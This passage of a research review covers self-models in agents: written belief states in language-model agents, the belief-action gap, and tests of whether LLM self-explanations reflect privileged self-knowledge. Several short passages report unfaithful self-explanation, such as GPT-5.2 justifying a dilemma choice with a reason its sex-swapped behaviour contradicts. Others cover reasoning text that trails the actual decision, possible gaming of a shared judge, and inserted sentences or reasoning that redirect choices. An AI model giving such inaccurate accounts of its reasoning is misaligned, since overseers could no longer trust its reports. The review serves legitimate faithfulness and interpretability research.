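When labels are scarce, Roy and colleagues suggest training with the few that exist or building helpful constraints into the self-model, but they tested neither.

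Later observations can partly replace the labels. If a robot reports a probability of 0.86 that the parcel is in the blue room and then goes there, the visit shows whether the parcel was there. At that probability, the robot should find the parcel in about nine of ten such visits, but after 20 trials without a look it would find it in only three or four. Training could use these outcomes to correct the decoder, but correcting the belief that the robot acts on would also require changing the memory or the policy.

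The robot mostly goes where it thinks the parcel is, so its reports about other rooms get little of this correction. Occasional visits to randomly chosen rooms would fix this but take extra time. A network may also learn a hidden variable that predicts its future images without connecting that variable to the words "blue room". Reports about possible observations, such as "if I enter the room with blue walls, I will see the parcel", are easier to ground because both the robot and a person can check them.

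A robot also needs to know which changes it caused. If the parcel has moved, the robot may have knocked it over, or a colleague may have collected it. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, separate the two by comparing an action $a$ with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{effect of } a \;=\; \mathbb{E}[x' \mid x, a] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[x' \mid x, \varnothing]$$

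Here $x$ is the current observation and $x'$ is the next. They train one network to predict the total change in the observation. Its prediction for doing nothing gives the outside change, and the rest of the total is the agent's own effect. This needs no labels for what caused a change. In the four-room example, the change when the agent does nothing is the relocation rate, which the agent from the other building had wrong.

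The method depends on several assumptions. The outside change must be the same whatever the agent does, which fails if a colleague moves parcels only when the robot leaves the room. The effects of actions must not change over time, as they would if the robot's motors wore out. The agent must act only on its current observation, because actions based on earlier observations can make a coincidence look like an effect. For example, if the robot goes to the blue room whenever it remembers seeing a courier, and couriers often take parcels, the comparison could suggest that going to the blue room makes parcels disappear.

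Every agent with a memory violates this last assumption. Including the memory state in the comparison might help if that state contains everything from the past that influenced the action. The robot could also wait at randomly chosen moments, so that its memory no longer determines when it does nothing.

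## Language-model agents that write down their beliefs

An agent that writes its beliefs in ordinary language can name a new room as soon as it finds one. The text can also replace the agent's record of the past, in which case it affects the agent's actions much more directly than an ordinary decoder's output does.

### When the report is the memory

A language-model agent usually chooses each action by rereading everything it has seen and done. This record grows with every step, and the important facts in it become harder to find. Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, replace the record with a short text about what the agent currently believes. One model updates the text and another acts on it:

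$$b_{t+1} = f(G, b_t, x_{t+1}), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim \pi(G, b_{t+1}, x_{t+1})$$

Here $G$ is the goal, $x_{t+1}$ is the new observation, and $b_t$ is the written belief, which only approximates an exact probability distribution. The equations have the same form as those for an ordinary memory state, but people can read this memory. Unlike the exact belief update, $f$ doesn't receive the agent's last action, so the model has to infer it from the new observation.

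The acting model doesn't receive the older observations, so they can affect its choice only through the text. In DaxDucks, by contrast, the agent had a working memory as well as a report, and it didn't need the report until Causal Self-Talk took that memory away. Another model could read the language-model agent's text, so predicting that agent's next action shouldn't require privileged access, an advantage only the agent would have.

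The text still might not control the action, because the acting model also sees the latest observation and could respond to that alone. The meaning of the words could also drift because the two models train together, as it could in Causal Self-Talk.

Discarding the record also makes mistakes in the text harder to correct. Suppose the agent wrongly writes that there is no cookbook in the kitchen. With the full record, it could reread the description of the kitchen, but with only the text, it would have no reason to doubt what it wrote and would have to go back to the kitchen to find the mistake.

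### Claims with certainty labels

In Agent-BRACE, the belief is a list of separate claims, such as "the east exit leads to the hallway". Each claim has one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The list must cover the agent's location, inventory and progress, the exits, and the objects relevant to the goal. It must not contain plans, which the acting model makes.

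The labels express uncertainty but give little indication of how old an observation is. "Confirmed" is for what the agent observes on the current turn, and "almost certain" is for earlier observations that nothing has since contradicted. An object seen 2 steps ago and one seen 90 steps ago therefore get the same label. That suits games in which objects stay where they are, but not the four-room example, where the agent should become less certain with time.

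A list of separate claims also leaves out how the claims depend on one another. For example, a key might be listed as "possible" in each of four rooms. If three turn out to be empty, the key must be in the fourth, but the model has to infer this itself because the list doesn't include the fact that there is only one key.

Singh and colleagues first trained the updating model on examples from a larger model, mainly to teach it the format. They then trained both models with reinforcement learning. The acting model gets a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails. The updating model gets a reward with five parts:

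| Reward | What earns it |
|---|---|
| State tracking | Adding new facts and removing claims that the latest observation contradicts |
| State correctness | Claims that are true and have a suitable label, with half credit for a true claim with the wrong label |
| Diversity | Spreading claims evenly over the seven labels |
| Task success | The agent eventually completing the task |
| Format | Following the required structure |

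The total is the average of the first four, multiplied by the format reward, so badly formatted text earns nothing. Another language model judges the first two. State tracking is the share of new facts that the text includes, multiplied by the share of its claims that are up to date. If the updating model records three of four new facts and one of its ten claims is out of date, its state-tracking score is $0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.675$.

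The diversity reward is meant to stop the model from giving everything the same label, but it can conflict with accuracy. An agent that has seen everything relevant should call every claim "confirmed", and would get no diversity reward.

### Results in text games

Singh and colleagues trained the agents on Quest, a text game about finding objects and opening doors, with a limit of 15 turns. They then tested the agents on larger Quest games and two other games, Treasure and Cooking, with up to 100 turns. They mainly compared these agents with a "direct action" agent, which was trained on the same success reward but chose actions based on its full history. The table shows the percentage of games each agent completed.

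| Model and method | Quest | Treasure | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 4.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, direct action | 56.0 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Agent-BRACE | 78.5 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 61.5 | 65.0 | 69.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, direct action | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Agent-BRACE | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 |

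Written beliefs helped in every game except Cooking with the larger model. There, Agent-BRACE scored 69.0%, no better than the untrained model, while direct action scored 75.5%. Three repeated runs gave nearly the same scores, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The judge's rewards may be part of the problem. When the researchers removed the rewards for state tracking and state correctness, the larger model's success in Cooking rose to 82.0%, but it fell to 72.0% in both Quest and Treasure. Perhaps training for accurate beliefs in Quest taught the model to record the facts needed for Quest, and a recipe with several ingredients requires different ones.

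Much of the benefit came from training the updating model. With this model frozen after its initial training, average success was 51.3% for the smaller model and 56.7% for the larger one. Replacing it with a summariser that used no certainty labels reduced the averages further, to 39.4% and 45.3%. Training the belief model as usual but limiting it to the labels "confirmed" and "unknown" reduced the averages by 4.5 and 14.0 points compared with the full method, so the intermediate labels seem useful.

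### Are the labels accurate?

To check the labels, Singh and colleagues gave each one a probability, such as 1 for "confirmed", 0.5 for "possible" and 0 for "unknown". They then calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). A lower score is better, and for the larger model in Quest it improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14.

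Singh and colleagues describe these scores as below the chance level of 0.25, but 0.28 is still above it. An agent that gave every claim a probability of 0.5 would have scored better.

The scoring of "unknown" probably explains much of this. The label means the agent has no evidence, but scoring it as a probability of 0 treats the claim as certainly false. In the first few steps, 68% of the claims labelled "unknown" were true, so they each added an average of 0.68 to the score. With a probability of 0.5, they would each have added 0.25. The strongest labels were much more accurate. At least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" claims were true.

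This also makes the improvement over time harder to interpret. The share of claims labelled "confirmed" rose from 21% to 52% during a game, and these claims add little to the Brier score. The score could therefore have fallen because the agent had seen more of the game, even if it had not become better at judging its own uncertainty.

The same model supplied the rewards in training and judged which claims were true in the evaluation. If it consistently labels certain false claims as true, the agent can learn to make those claims, and the evaluation will count them as correct. The scores also cover only the first 15 steps, while test games could last for 100. No game ran past 100 steps, so these results don't show how accurate a written belief would be after thousands of updates.

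### Checking beliefs against later observations

An agent can also learn from what it sees next, without a judge or access to the true state. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called ReBel that does this. At every step, a single model writes a belief, reasoning and an action. The belief is a set of true-or-false statements, with no degrees of certainty. The next prompt contains this belief and the two most recent actions, but not older observations.

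The next observation can usually check only some of the statements. ReBel rewards the share of these that turn out to be right:

$$r_t = \frac{\sum_k m_{t,k}\, C_{t,k}}{\sum_k m_{t,k}}$$

Here $m_{t,k}$ is 1 if statement $k$ can be checked against the observation and 0 if it can't, and $C_{t,k}$ is 1 if the observation supports the statement. If an agent writes five statements, and two can be checked against the next observation but only one of those is supported, the reward is 0.5. Statements that can't be checked yet go into a buffer. If the agent writes at step 3 that a key is in a box and opens the box at step 12, the result counts towards the reward for step 3.

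The delayed checks can give the wrong result if the world changes in the meantime. For example, if someone takes the key out at step 8, the method marks the belief as wrong even though it was true when the agent wrote it. Beliefs the agent never tests still go uncorrected.

ReBel also uses the written beliefs to compare actions, but only between steps with identical beliefs. Suppose an agent holds a clean mug in two attempts at a task and has written the same belief in both. If it goes to the table in one attempt and opens the fridge in the other, the later rewards help show which action was better.

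With the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, ReBel completed 93.2% of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and 75.1% of shopping tasks in WebShop. GRPO, a standard method that compares whole attempts by their final results, completed 72.8% and 56.8%. Episodes were short, with at most 30 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop.

Tang and colleagues also added the parts of ReBel one at a time in ALFWorld. Most of the improvement came from writing beliefs and using them to organise training, and little came from rewarding their accuracy. A GRPO agent that had learned the format from examples completed 60.9% of tasks. Prompting it to write beliefs raised this to 78.1%, and comparing actions under the same belief raised it to 93.0%. Rewarding accurate beliefs raised it to 96.9%, a gain of five tasks out of 128. This last gain may be partly chance, because success in the main experiment varied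 by about four points between runs.

### When a wrong belief stops progress

A wrong belief can also lead an agent to collect evidence that doesn't correct it. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, study this in agents that solve puzzles by asking questions. Belief deviation is their term for belief drift. They measure it by how little probability the belief $b$ gives to the true answer $s^\star$:

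$$\Psi(b) = -\log b(s^\star)$$

$\Psi$ is 0 if the agent is certain of the right answer, 0.69 if it gives that answer a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives it a probability of 0.01. Zou and colleagues assume that a language model's updates get worse as $\Psi$ grows, and that once $\Psi$ is large, the error grows at least in proportion to it. With some further technical assumptions, they prove that $\Psi$ stops falling on average if it rises above a certain threshold. They call the region beyond this threshold a belief trap.

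Even-Dar and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion for an agent that uses Bayes' rule and receives informative observations. Zou and colleagues' agent, however, may misread its observations and ask useless questions, so more evidence may not help it. Measurements on one task, with models of two sizes, fitted the assumption that errors grow in this way.

Belief traps can also damage training. If an agent asks four useful questions, gets stuck and then fails after 20 useless ones, training may penalise the useful questions along with the rest. To prevent this, a method called T³ ends a training attempt when progress appears to have stopped. In a puzzle about identifying hidden circuits, it ends the attempt when three questions in a row fail to rule out any candidate. T³ needs no written belief in most tasks, but in one about film preferences, the agent states its estimate at every turn,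 and the attempt ends if the estimate moves away from the truth twice in a row.

With the PPO learning algorithm, T³ raised success in the circuit puzzle from 61.7% to 77.8%. Ending attempts at random raised success to 69.0% when the probability of stopping was 0.1 per step, but reduced it to 57.5% when the probability was 0.2. Nearly half of T³'s gain could therefore come from shorter attempts alone. The results suggest that when an attempt ends also matters, but T³ provides no feedback on what the agent should have believed.

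In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to get the agent out of the trap while it is still working. Their system, PoS, involves no training. The agent writes down the relevant objects, their states and relationships, and its confidence and evidence. It also lists what it still has to find out and do. A separate component, using the same language model, checks each update for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and the agent then revises the text.

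PoS looks for traps by calculating a health score from recent steps:

$$\mathcal{H} = 1 - \max_X\left[P_X \max(S, R)\right]$$

Here $X$ is the list of things to find out or things to do, and $P_X$ is the share of its items that have stayed unresolved. $S$ is the share of steps without progress, and $R$ measures how often the agent's picture of the situation repeats. If every open question has stayed open and four of the last five steps made no progress, the score is 0.2 or lower. When the score is too low, PoS adds an instruction suited to the problem, such as avoiding an action that keeps leading back to the same situation.

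Luo and colleagues compared PoS with five other ways of managing an agent's history, using three language models on four benchmarks. PoS came first in all 12 comparisons. In ALFWorld, its lead over the best alternative was 16.4 points with Qwen3.7-Plus but only 2.2 with Kimi-K3 and 1.5 with GLM-5.3, both of which already scored above 90% without it. On a benchmark about diagnosing software failures, PoS led by 9 to 11 points with every model, so it can still help stronger models.

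The checks seem to matter as much as the written belief. With Qwen3.7-Plus in ALFWorld, PoS scored 88.8%, but only 73.9% without the contradiction checks and 73.1% without trap detection. Both lower scores are close to the best alternative's 72.4%. However, on the software-failure benchmark with the same model, the full system used about five times as many tokens as an agent that reread its full history.

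| Method | What the agent writes | What the method rewards or checks | Success without and with this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | Claims with seven certainty labels | Agreement with the game, according to a judge | 75.3% → 79.3% (three text games, Qwen3-4B) |
| ReBel | True-or-false statements | Agreement with later observations | 93.0% → 96.9% (ALFWorld) |
| T³ | Usually no belief | Whether the agent is still making progress | 61.7% → 77.8% (circuit puzzle, PPO) |
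| PoS | Objects, relations and open questions | Contradictions with the text or the evidence | 73.9% → 88.8% (ALFWorld, Qwen3.7-Plus) |

The tasks and models differ too much across the studies to rank the methods. The studies mainly measure task success, which is indirect evidence about how the beliefs affect behaviour. None of the main experiments replaced a written belief with a different one to see whether the agent's action changed to match.

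### The gap between belief and action

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* examines the step from belief to action more closely. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They compared the action the model chose after reasoning with the action it gave when made to answer immediately.

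They used probes to estimate the model's belief about its situation, including its position and whether it had the key. They also inferred how much the model valued each situation from the actions it chose. Let $g(s,a)$ be the inferred value of the situation that action $a$ leads to from state $s$. The expected regret of an action is how much worse it is, on average over the belief, than the best action in each state. It has two parts:

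$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\left[g(s,a')\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[g(s,a)\right]$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} g(s,a')\right] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\left[g(s,a')\right]$$

$R$ is the belief-action gap, the loss from not choosing the best action given the belief. $I$ is the loss from not knowing the state. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to a square where going right is worth 1 and going up is worth 0, and probability 0.4 to a square where the values are reversed. Going up has an expected value of 0.4 and going right has 0.6, so if the agent goes up, $R$ is 0.2. If it knew the square, it could get 1, so $I$ is 0.4 and the total regret is 0.6.

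| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state, $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning reduced the gap even though the decoded belief became less certain. The model therefore seems to have acted more consistently with its beliefs and values without gaining a clearer picture of the grid.

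The rise in uncertainty is hard to interpret because the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the model had the key, so the model did not need to remember or infer anything hidden. After long reasoning, its activations may have contained less information about its position in a form the probes could read. When the researchers instead asked the model about its situation during reasoning, its answers became slightly more certain around the point where its choice settled.

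The inferred values were also rough. In situations not used for fitting, they predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four actions. The researchers fitted the two sets of values separately, so the gap could have shrunk partly because the method's fit to the model's preferences changed. Some failures were clear without the inferred values. In three cases, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the way was blocked.

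The researchers then tried to change the model's choice. When they gave it reasoning from a different decision, it assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that reasoning had originally led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it would otherwise have chosen. Adding a single sentence saying that its second choice was correct also usually changed its answer. This always worked when the model gave its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and worked 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the answer only 9.6% of the time.

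Editing activations was much less effective. Pushing them in a direction associated with another action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more than pushing them in a random direction. Replacing the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases.

The experiment didn't compare written beliefs with internal ones, so it doesn't show that written beliefs control actions better. The added sentence recommended an action, so it was closer to a command than a belief about the grid. A sentence such as "the door is locked" would have been a better test. The activation edits also targeted the choice of action, and the experiment tried only a few kinds of edit at one site, so other edits might have worked.

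The written reasoning is also a poor guide to when the model settles on an action. Its preferred action typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text included a clear statement of the choice, the preference had nearly always settled before that statement, usually more than 500 tokens earlier.

### Following a belief or resisting it

Causal faithfulness can conflict with reliability. An agent with good evidence against an inserted belief should resist it, but doing so can make the agent less causally faithful.

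In *Agentic Critical Training*, for example, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show a model two possible actions in random order, one from an expert and one that the model itself suggested before training. The model reasons about them and gets a reward for choosing the expert's action. No reward depends on the content of the reasoning.

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B before and after this training on 400 new pairs of actions from ALFWorld. In one condition, they inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action, as if the model had written it, and then asked the model for its final choice.

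| Condition and result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning: correct choice | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| No reasoning: correct choice | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Wrong reasoning inserted: correct choice | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Wrong reasoning inserted: follows it | 81.75% | 28.25% |

A test that counts how often the model follows inserted reasoning would rate the original model as far more faithful. Yet the original model chose slightly better with no reasoning than with its own. Inserted reasoning strongly influenced its choices, but mostly made them worse.

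After training, the model followed the wrong argument much less often and was right much more often. It may have learned to weigh an argument against the description of the situation, which was still in the prompt, or to pay less attention to written reasoning in general. Accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75% without reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning still had some effect. The wrong argument still reduced accuracy to 30 points below its level with no reasoning.

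Liu and colleagues inserted only wrong arguments, and inserting correct ones too would help to separate these explanations. A model that weighs arguments should follow correct ones much more often than wrong ones, while a model that ignores them should choose about the same action either way. They also tested the model right after this stage, before the imitation learning and reinforcement learning that produce the finished agent, so the finished agent may respond differently.

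The fairer test suggested earlier, of whether a message changes behaviour by the right amount, would resolve much of this conflict. The model in Liu and colleagues' experiment could see its situation, so rejecting a bad argument would count in its favour.

Agent-BRACE would be a good system for testing both standards because it has separate models for updating the belief and acting on it. Suppose someone adds the claim "it is confirmed that the chest is in the bedroom" when the agent has never been in the bedroom. The acting model has no evidence against the claim, so it should go there if it needs the chest. If the chest isn't there, the updating model should remove the claim. Changing "confirmed" to "doubtful" should make the agent less likely to go to the bedroom, especially if it is far away.

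## Testing whether a self-explanation comes from self-knowledge

A language model can explain its own behaviour correctly without access to the computation that produced it. Suppose a model gets a multiple-choice question with the hint "A professor thinks the answer is B" and chooses B. Asked whether it would have chosen B without the hint, it answers no, and a rerun without the hint confirms this. The model may have drawn on that computation, or it may have reasoned that the question was hard and that language models tend to follow hints, which any other model could have done.

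Whether a self-explanation comes from self-knowledge matters most when a model is unusual, because a general theory of how models behave won't reveal a fault that only that model has. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that language models' descriptions of themselves are generic, and finds no sign that more capable models do better.

Some reports that look like self-knowledge come from evidence anyone could use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as well.

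### Why correct reports are not enough

Collecting more correct reports can't settle where they come from, as the workshop paper *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) argues. Let $H_I$ be the model's hidden state after researchers make a change named $I$, $C$ the prompt and $D$ any examples in it. The report $R$ could depend on the hidden state or only on the words:

$$R = g(H_I, C, D, \epsilon) \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = \phi(C, D, I, \eta)$$

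Here $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ are random noise, and in the second case $I$ is just a label. Suppose a model that uses its hidden state answers "angry" to a certain prompt 70% of the time and "calm" otherwise. A mechanism that ignores the state could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and answer "angry" if the number is below 0.7. Such a rule exists for every combination of prompt, examples and label, so the two mechanisms can produce identical records. An experimenter can distinguish them only by changing the hidden state while keeping the words the same.

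In the paper's experiment, researchers pushed the activations of three models towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded how each model then described its feelings. Next, they asked each unchanged model to predict what it would say if pushed towards one of these emotions, such as joy. Some prompts included four example answers that the model had given when pushed towards a different emotion, such as anger.

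The table shows how much the wrong examples shifted the predictions. Each score is the prediction's word overlap with the answer under the wrong emotion, minus its overlap with the answer under the named emotion. The last three rows show results from a more structured prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
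| Wrong emotion, no label | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Structured: no label | +0.012 | +0.053 | +0.067 |
| Structured: correct label | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Structured: false label | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

Wrong examples shifted all three models towards the wrong answer, and correct labels removed most of this effect. But the prompt with correct labels also told the models to ignore the content of the examples, so they may just have followed that instruction. False labels strengthened the effect only in Gemma.

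The models were also poor at the task without examples. Their predictions scored about −0.02, while repeating the answer under the named emotion would have scored between about −0.75 and −0.96. Nobody had changed the model's state when it made its prediction, so the prediction could not have been based on a changed state. The experiment is good evidence that examples sway such reports, but weak evidence about whether a model can report a state it is actually in.

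The paper proposes keeping the named change fixed, varying the surrounding examples and checking whether the report follows them. A model fails if the 95% interval for the examples' pull on its report lies entirely above zero. A model that gave the same report in every case would pass, so researchers also need to change the hidden state while keeping the words the same.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

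In most studies of self-explanation, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, so they know the possible cause in advance. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) search for causes that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE, gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. Another model flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs with each version.

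In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that returns random numbers, giving the range as 2 to 9 when the code returns 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b". The misleading names evidently caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The right answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed it by at most 15. They showed a model its own conversation and trained it to answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000, based on experiments that the larger model had run on itself.

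Neither model trained on questions about planted hints, but both improved at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer. The table gives their accuracy, calculated from the error rates in the paper. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same questions after reading the conversation.

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
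| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, suggested exam answer | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, suggested exam answer | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

The training also carried over to new investigations, including ones on prompts from PETRI, an automated tool for provoking bad behaviour. There, both models came within 0.03 of Opus on AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random true claim above a random false one. Since Opus had only read the conversations, these scores didn't require access to the models' internals.

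Training models to describe the causes in their own words worked less well. On new investigations, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Information about a model's activations did not help an outside predictor either. Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 when it used Gemma's conversations alone, and 0.808 when it could also consult a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of Gemma's activations. The descriptions usually included both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they made the causal link explicit for only 3 of the 479 claims where the feature did cause the behaviour.

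### Can another model predict just as well?

The usual test for privileged access is to train two models on the same data about one of them, then have both predict that model's behaviour. If that model's own predictions are better, it must have something the other lacks.

Karvonen and colleagues ran this test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each model on 23,944 questions about itself and, in a separate run, on the same number about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for models that explain themselves. In its experiments, the explainer's general capability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining its own behaviour.

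These results don't prove that the models lack privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that, because the questions were so varied, both models may still have been learning what Qwen usually does, and that any benefit from internal information might appear only later in training. They also suggest that the effect may be fragile.

### Evidence for privileged access

An earlier study found the opposite with the same two models. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama to predict whether removing a hint would change Qwen's answer, and what the new answer would be. Qwen was right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. In a second task, the models predicted how replacing some of Qwen's activations would affect its output. Qwen again did better, at 64.0% against Llama's 54.1%. Without training, Qwen scored below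 10% on both tasks.

Qwen could have had an advantage over Llama on hints without examining the computation behind its original answer. It could have silently answered the question as if the hint were absent, then compared the two answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this possibility self-simulation. If Llama did the same, it would get its own answer instead of Qwen's. According to Belinda Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability*, a fair test therefore gives the outside model equal resources and access to the target's inputs and outputs, so that it could run the same simulation by querying the target.

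Similarity between models could also explain why a model does well at explaining itself. In a third task, Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what Llama-3.1-8B's activations respond to, and scored how well the descriptions predicted the activations. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7, Qwen 21.1, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B at most 33.8. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 49.3. An explainer seems to need internal representations like the target's, which a closely related model also has. Self-explanation still has practical value because it takes less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on one measure, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

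Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, interprets this kind of evidence as showing a real advantage that comes from a model's access to its own learned abstractions. On this view, a model can be better at predicting itself without being explicitly aware of its own processing.

Guo and colleagues provide evidence that is harder to attribute to imitation. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own behaviour, again with a penalty for changing that behaviour, but used labels that all described Llama's behaviour. These labels matched Qwen's own on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's. They were right about Qwen 69% of the time, compared with 88% when the labels came from Qwen. Simply learning the labels could not produce this result, although self-simulation still could.

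Researchers can also give a model preferences that no general theory would predict. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment in which models learned to choose according to random weights, then reported those weights in separate conversations, where they couldn't see their choices. Models without this training could not guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01). *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses arbitrary preferences for the same reason. However, training on the choices may have stored a fact such as "I care a lot about price", which the model could recall without monitoring its decisions.

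The ability to decide and the ability to report can also develop separately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), faithful self-reports appeared suddenly in training, long after the models had learned to make the decisions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that interpreters built from the target model usually work better than those built from other models. There is therefore fairly good evidence that models have some advantage in explaining themselves, but much of it fits self-simulation or similar representations as well as it fits a model observing its own reasons.

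### Useful explanations without privileged access

An explanation can help people predict a model whatever its source. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this help with normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A_{\text{with}}$ is an observer's accuracy in predicting the model's answers after seeing its explanation, and $A_{\text{without}}$ is the accuracy without seeing it. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, or 30%. A misleading explanation gives a negative gain.

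In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another language model, the observer, then predicts what the first model will say about a patient who differs in only one or two features. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain from seeing the explanation was between 11% and 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women and explained that it was avoiding active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

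Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Some of this advantage may come from the reasoning that models write before they answer, but the Gemma models wrote none and still had an advantage. The comparison leaves out closely related models, so it can't show whether the advantage comes from self-knowledge or from similarity.

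Explanations written by another model produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. If two models both treat chest pain during exercise as decisive, either one can explain the other's diagnosis. Conversely, a model might accurately report an internal state that has no bearing on similar cases, and that report would have no predictive value.

### Networks that experiment on themselves

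A self-model can learn from experiments instead of introspection. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski built a network of 24 components and hid their roles from the learner. The learner disabled components one at a time or in pairs and measured how much the network's output changed. It then trained a self-model to predict the effect of disabling pairs it had not tried.

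Pairs matter because components can back each other up. The interaction between components $i$ and $j$ is

$$J_{ij} = C(\{i,j\}) - C(\{i\}) - C(\{j\})$$

If disabling either component alone changes the output by 0.01 but disabling both changes it by 0.30, then $J_{ij}$ is 0.28, and the components are redundant. A negative value means the components work only together, so once one is disabled, disabling the other changes the output little more.

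Over 30 runs, increasing the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 reduced the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. In a separate experiment, the error was 0.0138 with the true results and 0.0740 when Tomaszewski shuffled which result belonged to which pair. The self-model also helped the system choose which pair it could disable with the least damage. On a scale from 0 for the best choice to 1 for the worst, its choices averaged 0.26, compared with 0.38 for random ones. But the self-model did not significantly beat adding up the effects of the two components. It recognised redundant pairs well but mostly failed to recognise pairs that work only together.

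The self-model was a separate regression program trained on the experimental results. This self-knowledge is not privileged, because any outside system with the same results could have made the same predictions. The predictions are still useful, since someone can check each one by disabling the components.

### Tests for agents with a long memory

These experiments require running the same input repeatedly. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 to 30 responses to each version of a prompt, but a robot that has worked in a building for six months has reached its present situation only once.

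Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing copies of the robot's network and saved memory. The policy gives the probability of each action directly, so they don't need repeated samples.

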